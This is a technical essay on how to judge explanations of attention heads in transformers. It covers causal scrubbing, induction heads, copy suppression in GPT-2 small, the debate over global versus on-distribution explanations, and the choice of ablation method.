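Redwood reports its results as a percentage of loss recovered. It uses the formula for the fraction recovered in Scherlis's test, except that the scrubbed model's loss replaces the loss under the idealised pattern, and a chosen baseline's loss replaces the loss with the head ablated. The result is 100% if scrubbing leaves the loss unchanged and 0% if the scrubbed model's loss equals the baseline's. It can also be negative or greater than 100%, so it isn't a true fraction.

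A high recovery percentage can still go with poor predictions, depending on the baseline. For the parenthesis checker, the baseline was the loss after shuffling the correct labels, which pairs the model's very confident answers with unrelated inputs. The most detailed explanation recovered 72%, but its loss was 1.22. Since 26% of the sequences were balanced, always predicting a 26% chance of balance, whatever the input, would have given a loss of only 0.573. The researchers still considered the explanation meaningful, because a very confident model incurs a large loss for each wrong answer.

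### Testing the textbook account of induction

Redwood also applied the method to induction heads in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLP layers. Two heads in the second layer looked like induction heads, and one in the first layer looked like a previous-token head.

The test inputs were passages of web text that ended in tokens after which induction is often useful. The researchers did not check whether induction would give the right answer in each passage. The explanation therefore had to cover what determines when the model uses induction, as well as how the model carries it out.

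The model's loss on these passages was 0.160. Replacing the outputs of the two induction heads with their outputs on other passages raised it to 0.213. An explanation of the heads has to recover this difference of 0.053.

The textbook account makes three claims about an induction head's inputs:

- Its values come only from the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens when they enter the model.
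- Its queries also come only from the embeddings.
- Its keys come only from the previous-token head.

The claim about values recovered 90% of the difference when tested separately, the claim about keys 79%, and the claim about queries 51%. When tested together, the three claims recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. Someone who had tested only the values and keys would have thought the explanation nearly right.

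Before seeing the result, some of the researchers who worked on the original induction-head paper guessed how much the account would recover, and their guesses were roughly correct.

### Whether the previous-token head copies the previous token

The 79% for keys comes from testing two claims together. The first is that the keys depend on this head and no other part of the first layer, and the second is that it is a previous-token head. To test only the first, a researcher could leave the head intact and resample everything else that feeds the keys. A good result would show that the induction heads rely on this head, but not that it is a previous-token head, because a head that read the token two places back could also pass.

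The researchers therefore also scrubbed the inside of the head. They used a mask to separate what it reads from the previous position from what it reads elsewhere. If primes mark quantities from a second, randomly chosen text, the head's replacement output at position $i$ is

$$\tilde h_i = A'_{i,i-1}\,W_O W_V\,x_{i-1} \;+ \sum_{j \le i,\; j \ne i-1} A'_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x'_j$$

Only $x_{i-1}$, the vector at the previous position, comes from the text the model is predicting. The attention weights and the content of all other positions come from the second text. If the induction heads depended on this head reading from other positions, or adjusting its attention to the current text, the loss would rise.

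The loss did rise somewhat, since the test recovered only 79% of it. Scherlis's earlier test of previous-token heads recovered 99%, but it substituted a perfect previous-token pattern. Causal scrubbing substitutes a real pattern from another text, where the head may have attended elsewhere at the position that matters.

### Four refinements

The researchers then looked for the information that the textbook account had wrongly treated as irrelevant. The table gives the percentage of loss recovered at each stage.

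| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add what all first-layer heads read from nearby tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave several first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Describe most of those heads by a simple rule | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

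The first refinement accounts for many first-layer heads attending partly to the current token. This changes the token's representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads can adapt to the change during training. Heads other than the previous-token head may also attend substantially to the previous token. The refined explanation includes these contributions but still takes the first layer's attention weights from another text.

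The second refinement lets the induction heads compare short sequences instead of single tokens. If a text contains both "Marie Curie" and "Marie Antoinette", the words before "Marie" can help show which name to repeat.

The third deals with first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Their attention depends heavily on where those copies are, so a pattern from another text disrupts them. The researchers left these heads and the previous-token head untouched, and the result rose to 91%. But this also made the explanation less specific, because it no longer included an account of what those heads do. If every activation counted as relevant, nothing would be replaced and the result would be 100%, but nothing would be explained. A higher percentage is therefore an improvement only if the explanation is about as specific as before.

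The fourth refinement filled that gap with a rule. A first-layer head reads the token embeddings directly, so attending to another copy of a token has the same result as attending to the token itself. The researchers therefore described these heads as always attending to the current token and resampled whatever the rule did not capture. They applied this to the queries and treated the keys as in the second refinement. The result was 86%, slightly lower than before, but the explanation was much more definite.

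Much of the remaining loss came from the previous-token head, which does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", the tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe into two tokens, and at "ve" the head skips both and attends to "I". When the previous token is "a", the head tends to look two places back. It also behaves unusually at "to" and at full stops. The researchers wrote a crude rule that sorted positions into typical and atypical, and resampled the head's attention only from positions of the same type. This raised the result for keys from 91% to 94%, and the overall result from 86% to 89%. The original description of the head was good on average, but the induction heads also depended on the exceptions.

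### What the percentages mean

Causal scrubbing showed that the textbook account was incomplete, but it is much harder to tell how good an explanation with a score of 86% is. In a comment on the original post, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, wrote that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret these numbers. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%. An explanation with a lower score could be good enough for practical use, or so incomplete that it was nearly useless. He proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

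In a later comment, Shlegeris said the work mainly contributed negative results, which led Redwood to abandon interpretability research a few months afterwards. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and suggests that few people adopted causal scrubbing partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that the method had been used with some success on very small models, including ones trained to do modular arithmetic. Both observations fit the evidence here, since even the two-layer model needed several corrections to reach 89%.

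### False explanations that pass

A bad score from causal scrubbing is strong evidence that an explanation is missing something, but a good score is weaker evidence that the explanation is right. Redwood acknowledged this from the start. Some heads, like the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit, work against a behaviour. An explanation that omits them can overestimate how much the remaining heads contribute, which can hide the fact that it also omits heads that help.

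Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, used small artificial programs whose workings they knew exactly to study the problem. The method worked well in their first experiment. They took a program that added four numbers in a certain order and tested all 24 possible orders as explanations. The correct explanation had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels, and explanations that got more steps wrong generally had higher losses.

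In some cases, false explanations passed the test because errors cancelled in the average. In one, the task is to add a list of numbers in which the last is always 1 or −1. The program adds them correctly but then adds 2 by mistake, so its answer is always 2 too high. The false explanation is that the program ignores the last number.

To test this explanation, causal scrubbing replaces the last number with one from another list:

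| True last number | Replacement | Share of runs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 |

The average error is 2, the same as for the intact program, so the false explanation recovers 100%. Half of the individual errors have changed, but the changes cancel out. They can cancel only because the intact program makes mistakes, since a program with no errors can't improve on some inputs to make up for getting worse on others. Language models always have some loss on ordinary text, so the problem applies to them too.

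Scheurer and colleagues also show that an explanation can pass by giving the right outputs on the test inputs, without describing how the program computes them. Their program takes two whole numbers from 1 to 9 and checks whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$. The explanation is that it checks whether $x_0 > x_1$. The two checks always give the same answer for positive numbers, so the explanation passes scrubbing. But if $x_0 = 2$ and $x_1 = -1$, then $x_0 > x_1$ is true and $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ is false.

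### Replies to the objections

In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls*, one of causal scrubbing's developers replied that the second problem depends on how detailed the explanation is. If someone claims only that a program sorts a list, causal scrubbing can't reveal which sorting method it uses. If they claim that it uses quicksort and map the steps of quicksort onto parts of the program, scrubbing can reveal that it uses another method. This is a good reply for claims about intermediate steps, but it doesn't help when two descriptions of the same step agree on every test input, because they then allow the same replacements.

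To address cancellation, Shlegeris suggested searching for the set of permitted replacements that makes an explanation look worst, instead of choosing replacements at random. He thought this was equivalent to letting an opponent add further detail to the explanation. Another commenter pointed out that an opponent could make the test harsher by replacing many different values with a single one.

In the addition example, the harsher version would catch this false explanation, while Shlegeris's version would miss it. In Shlegeris's version, adding detail restricts which lists can exchange their last numbers, but every permitted exchange still works in both directions, so the average error stays at 2. The harsher version replaces every last number with 1, which raises the average error to 3, because the error stays at 2 when the true number is 1 and becomes 4 when it is −1.

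A simpler remedy is to compare the scrubbed model with the original on each input, or to compare their full output distributions. When a commenter asked why causal scrubbing did not already do this, the reply was that researchers often want to explain an average, such as why a model does well on a validation set. If unrelated features in a model interfere with each other at random, an explanation that leaves out the interference will do badly on individual inputs, but knowing about the interference would not help predict whether the main mechanism will work on new data.

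This reply is reasonable if the deviations are random, but a researcher who looks only at the average can't tell whether they are. GPT-2 small's rare errors on the indirect-object task looked like noise in the average, but Zhang and colleagues traced many of them to information about the object in the sentence. Checking individual inputs as well would take little extra effort, and Redwood researchers told Scheurer and colleagues that they had started doing so.

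### Weight-sparse transformers and the case for mean ablation

Researchers have more recently treated causal scrubbing as the standard to aim for, while using easier tests. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which makes its role easier to trace.

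They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right type of quotation mark. For each task, an automated search looked for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss when every activation outside it was replaced with its mean over the full training data. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with a similar training loss.

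Gao and colleagues say plainly that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". They divide the standard into two conditions:

- If two activations mean the same thing according to the explanation, swapping them should not affect performance. The circuits met this condition on some tasks but not on others.
- Any activation that is irrelevant according to the explanation should be replaceable with any value it takes on the training data. Mean ablation tests a weaker version of this, because it uses only the average value. In early experiments, the full condition was much harder to meet.

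They nevertheless argue that using the mean does little harm. An unnatural average value can affect the result only if the circuit depends on parts outside it, and then it should usually lower performance, so mean ablation would tend to make circuits look worse than they are. To check whether the model needs the variation that averaging removes, they also ablated the circuits themselves and left the rest of the models intact, and performance collapsed.

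The collapse shows that the models depend on these circuits, but not that the circuits are enough without help from the replacement values. The argument that unnatural values usually do harm is also weaker here, because the search selected each circuit for its low loss under mean ablation. If some average values happen to help, the search will tend to favour circuits that benefit from them. Geng and colleagues also found that mean ablation misranked circuits nearly three times as often as resample ablation, which is another reason for caution.

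Gao and colleagues have a better argument against one common form of resampling, which swaps activations between two nearly identical prompts. In one of their tasks, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations never changes the name. The test therefore misses the part of the circuit that copies the name, although the model needs the name to find the right variable. Mean ablation removes the name, so it can detect that part. Causal scrubbing avoids the problem by drawing replacements from the whole test distribution.

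They also tried the kind of practical test Shlegeris had proposed. In one circuit, an attention head estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a very long list should dilute the average, and the model should close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused the model to make errors, as the explanation predicted. This is good evidence for the averaging mechanism that doesn't depend on a choice of ablation.

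It doesn't establish that the other circuits are faithful. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a follow-up from the Anthropic Fellows Program, reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect the models' true computations. Even a faithful circuit would explain its components only on the inputs for one task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) describes studying one behaviour at a time as the dominant approach to finding circuits. Gao and colleagues checked parts of the quotation-mark circuit on the full training data and found that some kept a single meaning but others did not.

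## Third view: an explanation must describe the head on all inputs

Task-based ablation and causal scrubbing both test an explanation on a chosen set of inputs, so a good result supports it only for those inputs. The third view holds that an explanation of a head should describe what the head does on any text, including text unlike anything researchers have tried.

Chris Olah, who led the research that Elhage and colleagues published, argued for this view in the comments on a post by Buck Shlegeris about one-layer transformers. He distinguished a "global story", which describes the mechanism itself and so should apply to every input, from an "on distribution story", which describes what the mechanism does on the inputs that occur in practice. The second kind can be simpler because it leaves out possibilities that don't arise on those inputs, but it may fail on inputs where they do.

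Olah wants global explanations, which cover all inputs, because he mainly wants to know whether a model will be safe on inputs outside its training distribution. An explanation tied to a narrow set of inputs doesn't clearly help answer that question. He worries much more about narrow explanations than about global ones with gaps. People can see a gap, but they won't notice that an explanation works only on the test inputs until they try it on others.

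Olah had seen this happen in Anthropic's early days, when he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He quickly found patterns and began to form an explanation, but it no longer held when he went back to the full training distribution. The components he thought he understood were doing other things there, and for many of them those other things were their main function. Olah says that this was a casual investigation, far less rigorous than causal scrubbing, and one anecdote can't show how common the problem is.

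He even suggested that training a toy model on a narrow task might be better than studying a real model on that task. In a real model, many circuits share components, and some of those circuits become active only on text outside the task. A toy model is trained only on the task, so an explanation can cover everything it was trained to do. A Redwood researcher mostly agreed. After skimming at least 10,000 passages of web text, he thought sentences like those in the indirect-object task were far from typical of what GPT-2 small had learned to predict.

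### Rules read from the weights

The argument began when Elhage and colleagues described a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers as a table of which tokens tend to follow which, plus a set of rules called skip-trigrams. In the rule "keep … in → mind", the model raises the probability of "mind" if the current token is "in" and "keep" appeared earlier. Two numbers describe the rule. The QK circuit gives the attention score from "in" to "keep", and the OV circuit gives how much attending to "keep" raises the logit of "mind".

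A researcher can calculate both numbers by multiplying weight matrices, without running the model on any text. The resulting table for a single head's OV circuit has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared understanding the model this way to understanding a giant linear regression. In their view, nobody could keep every entry in mind, but the algorithm was no longer a mystery. If they were right, the weights of a one-layer model would explain what it does on all inputs.

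Shlegeris replied that one-layer transformers can do things no set of skip-trigrams can. The softmax divides a total attention of 1 among the tokens, so a head that attends more to one token must attend less to the others. The effect of "keep" on "mind" therefore depends on everything else in the text. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but Shlegeris objected that they don't develop the point.

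A commenter on the post gave an example in which the rule "keep … in → mind" stays the same, but the effect of a second "keep" depends on the competition for attention. Suppose only "keep" and a default token at the start of the text compete. If "keep" scores 10 and the default token scores 0, one "keep" already takes nearly all the attention, and a second makes almost no difference. If "keep" scores 0 and the default token scores 5, one "keep" takes 0.7% of the attention and two take 1.3%, so the effect nearly doubles.

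### Four strings

Shlegeris illustrated his point with a task in which only four strings ever occur: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model must predict the fourth character from the first three. When the string starts with A, C is followed by T and D by F, after the Q; when it starts with B, this is reversed.

Skip-trigrams can't solve this task. At Q, a set of skip-trigrams gives each earlier character a fixed effect on the answer. Let $s_A$ be the amount by which A raises the logit of T relative to that of F, define $s_B$, $s_C$ and $s_D$ in the same way, and let $k$ be the effect of Q itself. To get all four strings right, the model needs

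$$k+s_A+s_C>0,\qquad k+s_B+s_D>0,\qquad k+s_A+s_D<0,\qquad k+s_B+s_C<0.$$

The first two inequalities add up to $2k+s_A+s_B+s_C+s_D>0$, and the last two add up to $2k+s_A+s_B+s_C+s_D<0$, so the four can't all be true.

A one-layer transformer with two heads solves the task easily. The table gives Shlegeris's attention scores at Q and what each head writes when it attends to a character.

| Character | Head 1 score | Head 1 writes | Head 2 score | Head 2 writes |
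|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | Nothing | 100,000 | Nothing |
| B | 100,000 | Nothing | −100,000 | Nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −100,000 | Nothing | −100,000 | Nothing |

On ACQ, head 1 has a score of 0 for C and −100,000 for the other two characters, so it attends to C and writes T. Head 2 attends to A and writes nothing. On BCQ, head 1 attends to B and writes nothing, while head 2 attends to C and writes F. A and B affect the answer only by determining which head attends to the second character.

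Someone who read skip-trigrams off these weights would find "C … Q → T" in head 1 and "C … Q → F" in head 2. If the two heads write with equal strength, these rules cancel, as do the rules for D. The model would then seem to have no preference on any of the four strings, although it gets them all right.

Shlegeris also described how the problem might arise in a real model. Suppose a head looks for nouns in news articles and suggests related nouns. When Python keywords are present, it attends strongly to them instead and writes nothing, which keeps it from suggesting nouns in code. A researcher who studied only the head's noun rules would never discover that it is inactive in Python files. Shlegeris argued that nobody should rule out this possibility without evidence, though he did not claim that any model works this way. He concluded that a model's internals depend closely on its data, and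 that researchers should accept this instead of trying to understand models without reference to their inputs.

There is some evidence that the competition matters in trained models. Participants in REMIX, a Redwood research programme, tested how well skip-trigrams describe a one-layer model, and Shlegeris summarised their answer as "somewhat but not excellently". *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a trained one-layer model whose two heads solved a task perfectly. The heads seemed to use nested if-else conditions, in which what a head copies depends on tokens it does not attend to. This is the same kind of trick as in the four-string example, but the model learned it in training instead of having its scores set by hand.

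### Binding affinities

Olah called the example clarifying and admitted that he had not realised competition between skip-trigrams could produce this behaviour. He did not accept that it ruled out a global explanation, and compared attention to the binding of proteins. Proteins differ in their affinity, or how strongly they tend to bind to one another, and a rival with a much higher affinity can block a binding. Proteins can still be described by their affinities, as long as the description includes this competition.

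In this analogy, the global story is a table of affinities plus the rule that the protein with the stronger affinity binds. The on-distribution story is a list of which proteins block which others in practice. The list is shorter because it covers only proteins that meet, but it doesn't help with new combinations.

The same is true of the four-string model. An on-distribution explanation might be that head 1 supplies the answer after A and head 2 supplies it after B. This is correct for every string in the data, but it gives no clear prediction for ABCQ, which contains both A and B. With the table of scores and the softmax, we can easily work out, without knowing which strings are common, that head 1 attends to B, head 2 attends to A, and neither writes anything, so the model assigns T and F equal probability.

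Shlegeris was right that a list of skip-trigrams leaves out part of the mechanism, and Olah was right that the missing part is a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the data. They still disagree about whether a person can use the resulting account. With five characters, anyone can check every combination, but a model with 50,000 tokens has too many to check. To shorten the account, a researcher has to leave some combinations out, and the natural choice is to keep the ones that occur in the data. In models with more layers, a head's scores also depend on what earlier layers have written, so a table of token pairs is not enough.

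Olah still saw some use for data. He compared it to having traces of a running program when reverse-engineering its code. Data can also help to separate useful behaviour from quirks. The model implements both "keep … in mind" and "keep … in bay", so one cannot tell from the weights alone that the first is a success and the second a bug. He was also reluctantly willing to base parts of an explanation on the entire training distribution, if there was a compelling theoretical argument that it captured everything and would generalise.

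Olah thought that some heads might already have simple global descriptions. Another participant objected that induction heads also do other things. Olah answered that most of them are at least primarily induction heads, and that previous-token heads are even clearer examples of heads with one function. But he based this on an informal look at many random examples of text, which is evidence about the training distribution. The previous-token head that Redwood tested also had exceptions at "a", "to" and curly apostrophes. If those tokens change its scores, then even a head that attends mainly by position is subject to the competition Shlegeris described.

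Olah and his colleagues have since found another obstacle. Models represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, and this creates connections between unrelated features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these connections a central issue in moving from explanations of single examples to a global analysis. A follow-up from Transformer Circuits Thread, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describes the hope of reading a network like a computer program, but reports that the weights include large connections that make little sense. Its summary describes two ways of sorting them. One estimates how much each weight affects the function the model computes. The other ablates a weight and measures the change in loss on some set of texts, so it relies on data to decide which weights to read,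 even when the goal is to read them directly.

### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2023) is the fullest attempt so far to describe a head across a model's whole training distribution. Its subject is L10H7, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. This head is one of the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit, so on that task alone it seems to make the model worse.

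According to McDougall and colleagues, the head has one main job on all text, which they call copy suppression. It takes three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. L10H7 detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other tokens, such as "war", more likely.

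Copying a word from earlier in the text is often a good guess, but a model that relies on it too much will be overconfident. In the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary", and L10H7 attends to "Mary" and makes that prediction less confident, without responding to anything specific to indirect objects. The same mechanism can also cause self-repair, because L10H7 has less to suppress when a researcher removes a head that copies.

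McDougall and colleagues tested the description on ordinary text from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that L10H7 helped most, which accounted for half of its total benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if a token from the text was among the model's ten most confident predictions just before the head, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. About 80% of the sample met all three criteria.

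They also found that most of the head's effect comes from what it writes directly to the logits. Ablating that direct contribution raised the average loss by about 0.010 nats, while ablating its effects through later components raised it by about 0.002. The model's normal loss was about 3.03 nats, so this well-studied head has little effect on GPT-2 small's average loss.

### Evidence from the weights

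The weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on a sample of text. For the OV circuit, McDougall and colleagues calculated how attending to each token in the vocabulary would change the logit of every other token:

$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Here $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the model's first MLP layer, $W_{OV}$ is the product of the head's value and output matrices, and $W_U$ turns the result into logits. The formula includes $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ because later parts of GPT-2 small get information about tokens mainly from its output. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, each token should lower its own logit more than almost any other logit. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten lowered most. Many of the exceptions were words such as "of", "the" and "to".

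For the QK circuit, McDougall and colleagues assumed that the model was predicting a single token and calculated which token the head would then attend to most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token. But the head might only have been matching similar vectors, because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to produce logits. To check, they replaced the prediction with the model's representation of an input token. The match became much weaker, which suggests that the head responds to predictions.

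This is close to what Olah wanted, because the tables cover nearly every token and involve no test distribution. But they rely on the assumption that a position contains information about only one token, and they cover only pairs of tokens. Shlegeris's objection still applies. The tables show that a predicted "love" matches an earlier "love" better than it matches any other token, but not how much attention "love" gets in a text with several other plausible predictions. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain exactly when the head suppresses a token, or by how much.

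### Removing everything except copy suppression

To find out how much of the head's behaviour the description covers, they designed an explanation-preserving ablation, which they call copy-suppression-preserving ablation. Write $r_{DS}$ for what position $S$ contributes to the head's output at position $D$:

$$r_{DS}=A_{DS}\,W_{OV}\,x_S$$

The ablation then has three steps:

1. Use the logit lens to see what the model is predicting at $D$ just before the head. The logit lens converts the residual stream to logits early, as if the remaining layers did not exist.
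2. Rank the tokens in the text by how strongly the model predicts them. Keep the contributions from the top 5% and replace all others with their averages.
3. Reduce each remaining contribution to its effect on its own token. If $u_S$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of the token at $S$, scaled to length 1, replace $r_{DS}$ with $\min(0,\; r_{DS}\cdot u_S)\,u_S$.

The second step tests the claim about attention, and the third tests the claim about what the head writes. At "and" in "All's fair in love and", the ablation keeps the contribution from "love", because the model strongly predicts that token. It then keeps only the part of that contribution that makes "love" less likely. If the contribution also made "war" more likely, the ablation would remove that effect.

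McDougall and colleagues compared the result with mean ablation of the head's direct contribution. For each, they measured how far the model's predictions moved from the originals, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and averaged over OpenWebText:

$$\text{effect explained}=1-\frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean ablation}}}$$

The result was 76.9%, which means that if mean ablation moved the predictions by an average of 0.100 nats, keeping only copy suppression would move them by 0.023. The figure covers only the head's direct contribution to the logits. It doesn't measure how often the head suppresses copies, or how much of the head's benefit to the model the description accounts for.

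Other measures give quite different results. Measured by the average change in loss, the description explained 82% of the head's effect. But helpful and harmful changes cancel in this average, and L10H7 worsens the loss on almost as many predictions as it improves. When McDougall and colleagues measured the size of the change regardless of direction, the figure fell to 45%. The description did better on the 1% of predictions that mean ablation disturbed most, where it explained 88.1% of the effect on the Kullback–Leibler measure.

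Zero is also a misleading baseline for this score. McDougall and colleagues applied the same kind of ablation to the other heads in the last three layers, and many scored above 50%, although most heads do not suppress copies. L10H7 had the highest score, which supports the description. But a score of 50% would have been poor evidence of copy suppression, and part of L10H7's 76.9% probably reflects what almost any head in those layers would score.

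### What the head reads

The biggest gap in the explanation is how L10H7 detects a prediction. The simplest account is that its query comes from the part of the residual stream that raises the predicted token's logit. The copy-suppression-preserving ablation doesn't test this, because it uses the model's predictions to select tokens but keeps the head's real attention weights on those tokens.

In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention. For each earlier token, they kept only the part of the query input that pointed in that token's logit direction. They left what the head writes unchanged, so the simple account should have passed easily if it was right.

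| What the ablation restricts | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| What the head writes | 81.1% |
| Which tokens it can draw on | 95.2% |
| Both of these | 76.9% |
| Its query, to the predictions alone | 25% |
| Its query, to predictions of the token and related words, with learned corrections for each token | 61% |

The related words in the last row include plurals, different capitalisations and words with the same root. They matter because the head often suppresses a word related to the token it attends to. For example, it can suppress "prison" when it attends to "prisons". The learned corrections also helped, but they are fitted numbers and don't explain what information the head uses.

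The remaining information comes from parts of the residual stream that do not raise the predicted token's logit, and McDougall and colleagues do not know what those parts represent. They think the head is still doing copy suppression when it uses them. The last version in the table failed badly on 57 of 6,000 predictions, and in 39 of these failures the head attended most to a capitalised word. This suggests that the reconstructed query did not pick out names that the real head would suppress.

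### Beyond the training distribution

The description has had some success on unusual text. Olsson and colleagues had found heads that do the opposite of induction. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, these heads lower the logit of the token that came next the first time. Copy suppression predicts this, since the induction heads predict that token and L10H7 suppresses it. McDougall and colleagues measured suppression on random sequences and on indirect-object sentences in several families of models. Among heads that suppressed the right answer on both, the two scores were strongly correlated. A researcher who studied only one of these tasks could have mistaken a general mechanism for a specialised one.

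Another test uses prompts containing false statements, where the model can either copy the false word from the prompt or recall the true fact. For these prompts, *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that L10H7 and another suppressing head, L11H10, accounted for almost 70% of the total contribution against the false word.

*Causality for Natural Language Processing* reports that these two heads, which favour the true fact, attend mainly to the false word. This is exactly what copy suppression predicts. Heads that recall facts might be expected to attend to the subject of the fact instead.

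The description transfers less well to other models. McDougall and colleagues found suppressing heads in Llama 2, but these heads had much weaker effects, and some suppressed copies on ordinary text but not on repeated random sequences. L10H7 may also be unusually simple. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), which examined how models answer questions with several correct answers, found that most heads both promote and suppress tokens.

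None of this is the theoretical argument Olah asked for. One could build such an argument by showing why training produces a suppressing head, since that might indicate what the head will do on new text. McDougall and colleagues speculate that training produces one to reduce overconfidence, to correct naive copying by earlier heads, or to stop the model from repeating the current token, which is a risk when the model uses the same matrix to embed tokens and compute logits.

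Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, provide some support for the second reason. They tracked Pythia models on the indirect-object task, using public checkpoints from throughout training. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model chose the correct name only 31.7% of the time, preferring the repeated one. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, while the head that would later suppress it gave it less than 1% of its attention. The suppression developed as the model's accuracy recovered. We would expect this order if suppression corrects copying, but it doesn't prove that the head formed for that reason.

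In the much smaller model studied in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), one head learned to suppress what another was copying. The two heads worked in parallel, so the suppressing head could not read the other's output and can't have been responding to an error it had detected. Heads with the same effect may therefore need different explanations.

The unexplained part of L10H7's query is the most direct reason to doubt that its description holds on all inputs. In the indirect-object task, the name movers write both the prediction of a name and an unidentified signal that L10H7 also reads. As long as the two occur together, "attends to the token the model is predicting" describes the head well. If the model predicted a repeated word without producing the other signal, L10H7 might not attend to that word, and the current explanation gives no way to predict whether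 it would.

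## Does the size of the drop measure the head's contribution?

Researchers often score an explanation as a fraction of an ablation effect. The 99% that Redwood recovered for its previous-token heads is a share of the damage from ablating those heads, and the 76.9% for L10H7 is a share of the change that mean ablation caused. If ablation mismeasures a head's contribution, these percentages are wrong too.

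The measured drop can be too large because the replacement value itself disrupts the model. It can be too small because later components compensate for the missing head, or because many heads contribute to the same behavior. It can also be close to meaningless if the code removed something other than the head, or if the score was already about as low as it could go.

### How much the score depends on the procedure

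In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) rescored the published indirect-object circuit under small variations of the original test. The original test used mean ablation on whole heads, and the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

Cutting individual connections between heads, instead of replacing whole heads, raised the score. Miller and colleagues think this version represents the explanation best, because the explanation is a list of connections. But its median score was well over 100%, which means that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ignoring the token positions named in the explanation also lowered the score. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit's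 output favored the wrong name.

The score also depended on whether the circuit's logit difference was divided by the full model's before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.05, or about 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. The original study averaged first. When Miller and colleagues divided first, the score was much higher, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

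They argue that there is often no single correct procedure, because the choice of ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer whose workings are known exactly, because researchers compiled its weights from a program. At each position, it computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection gives its attention head information about each token's position, which is the same in every text. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys the information and makes the connection seem essential.

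Earlier researchers had treated the circuit identified by zero ablation as the true one and concluded that three automated methods failed to find it. Those methods relied on resampling. When Miller and colleagues compared the methods' results with the circuit identified by resampling, all three matched it perfectly.

A previous-token head raises the same problem. In a model like GPT-2, which adds position information to the residual stream, much of what the head needs to find the previous position is the same in every text. With zero ablation, the source of that information would count as part of the mechanism, while with resampling it might not.

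### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson try to settle the choice of replacement value by asking how well the model could have done on the test inputs if the head had carried no information about the input. Zero, mean and resample ablation all remove that information, because none of them chooses a replacement based on the current text. If one does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing, in which the replacement misleads later components, rather than from lost information.

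They therefore use the constant that does the least damage, and call this optimal ablation:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[L\big(M_{h \leftarrow a}(x),\, M(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_{h \leftarrow a}(x)$ is its prediction when the constant $a$ replaces the head's output, and $L$ measures how far apart the two are.

Choosing the replacement at random can't do better than the best constant, as long as the choice ignores the input. Suppose the head has only two possible outputs. Using the first on every input raises the loss by 0.1 nats, and using the second raises it by 0.5. Resample ablation that draws each half the time raises it by 0.3, the average of the two. An average is never lower than its smallest term, so no random mix of the two outputs can raise the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and the best constant raises it by at most that much.

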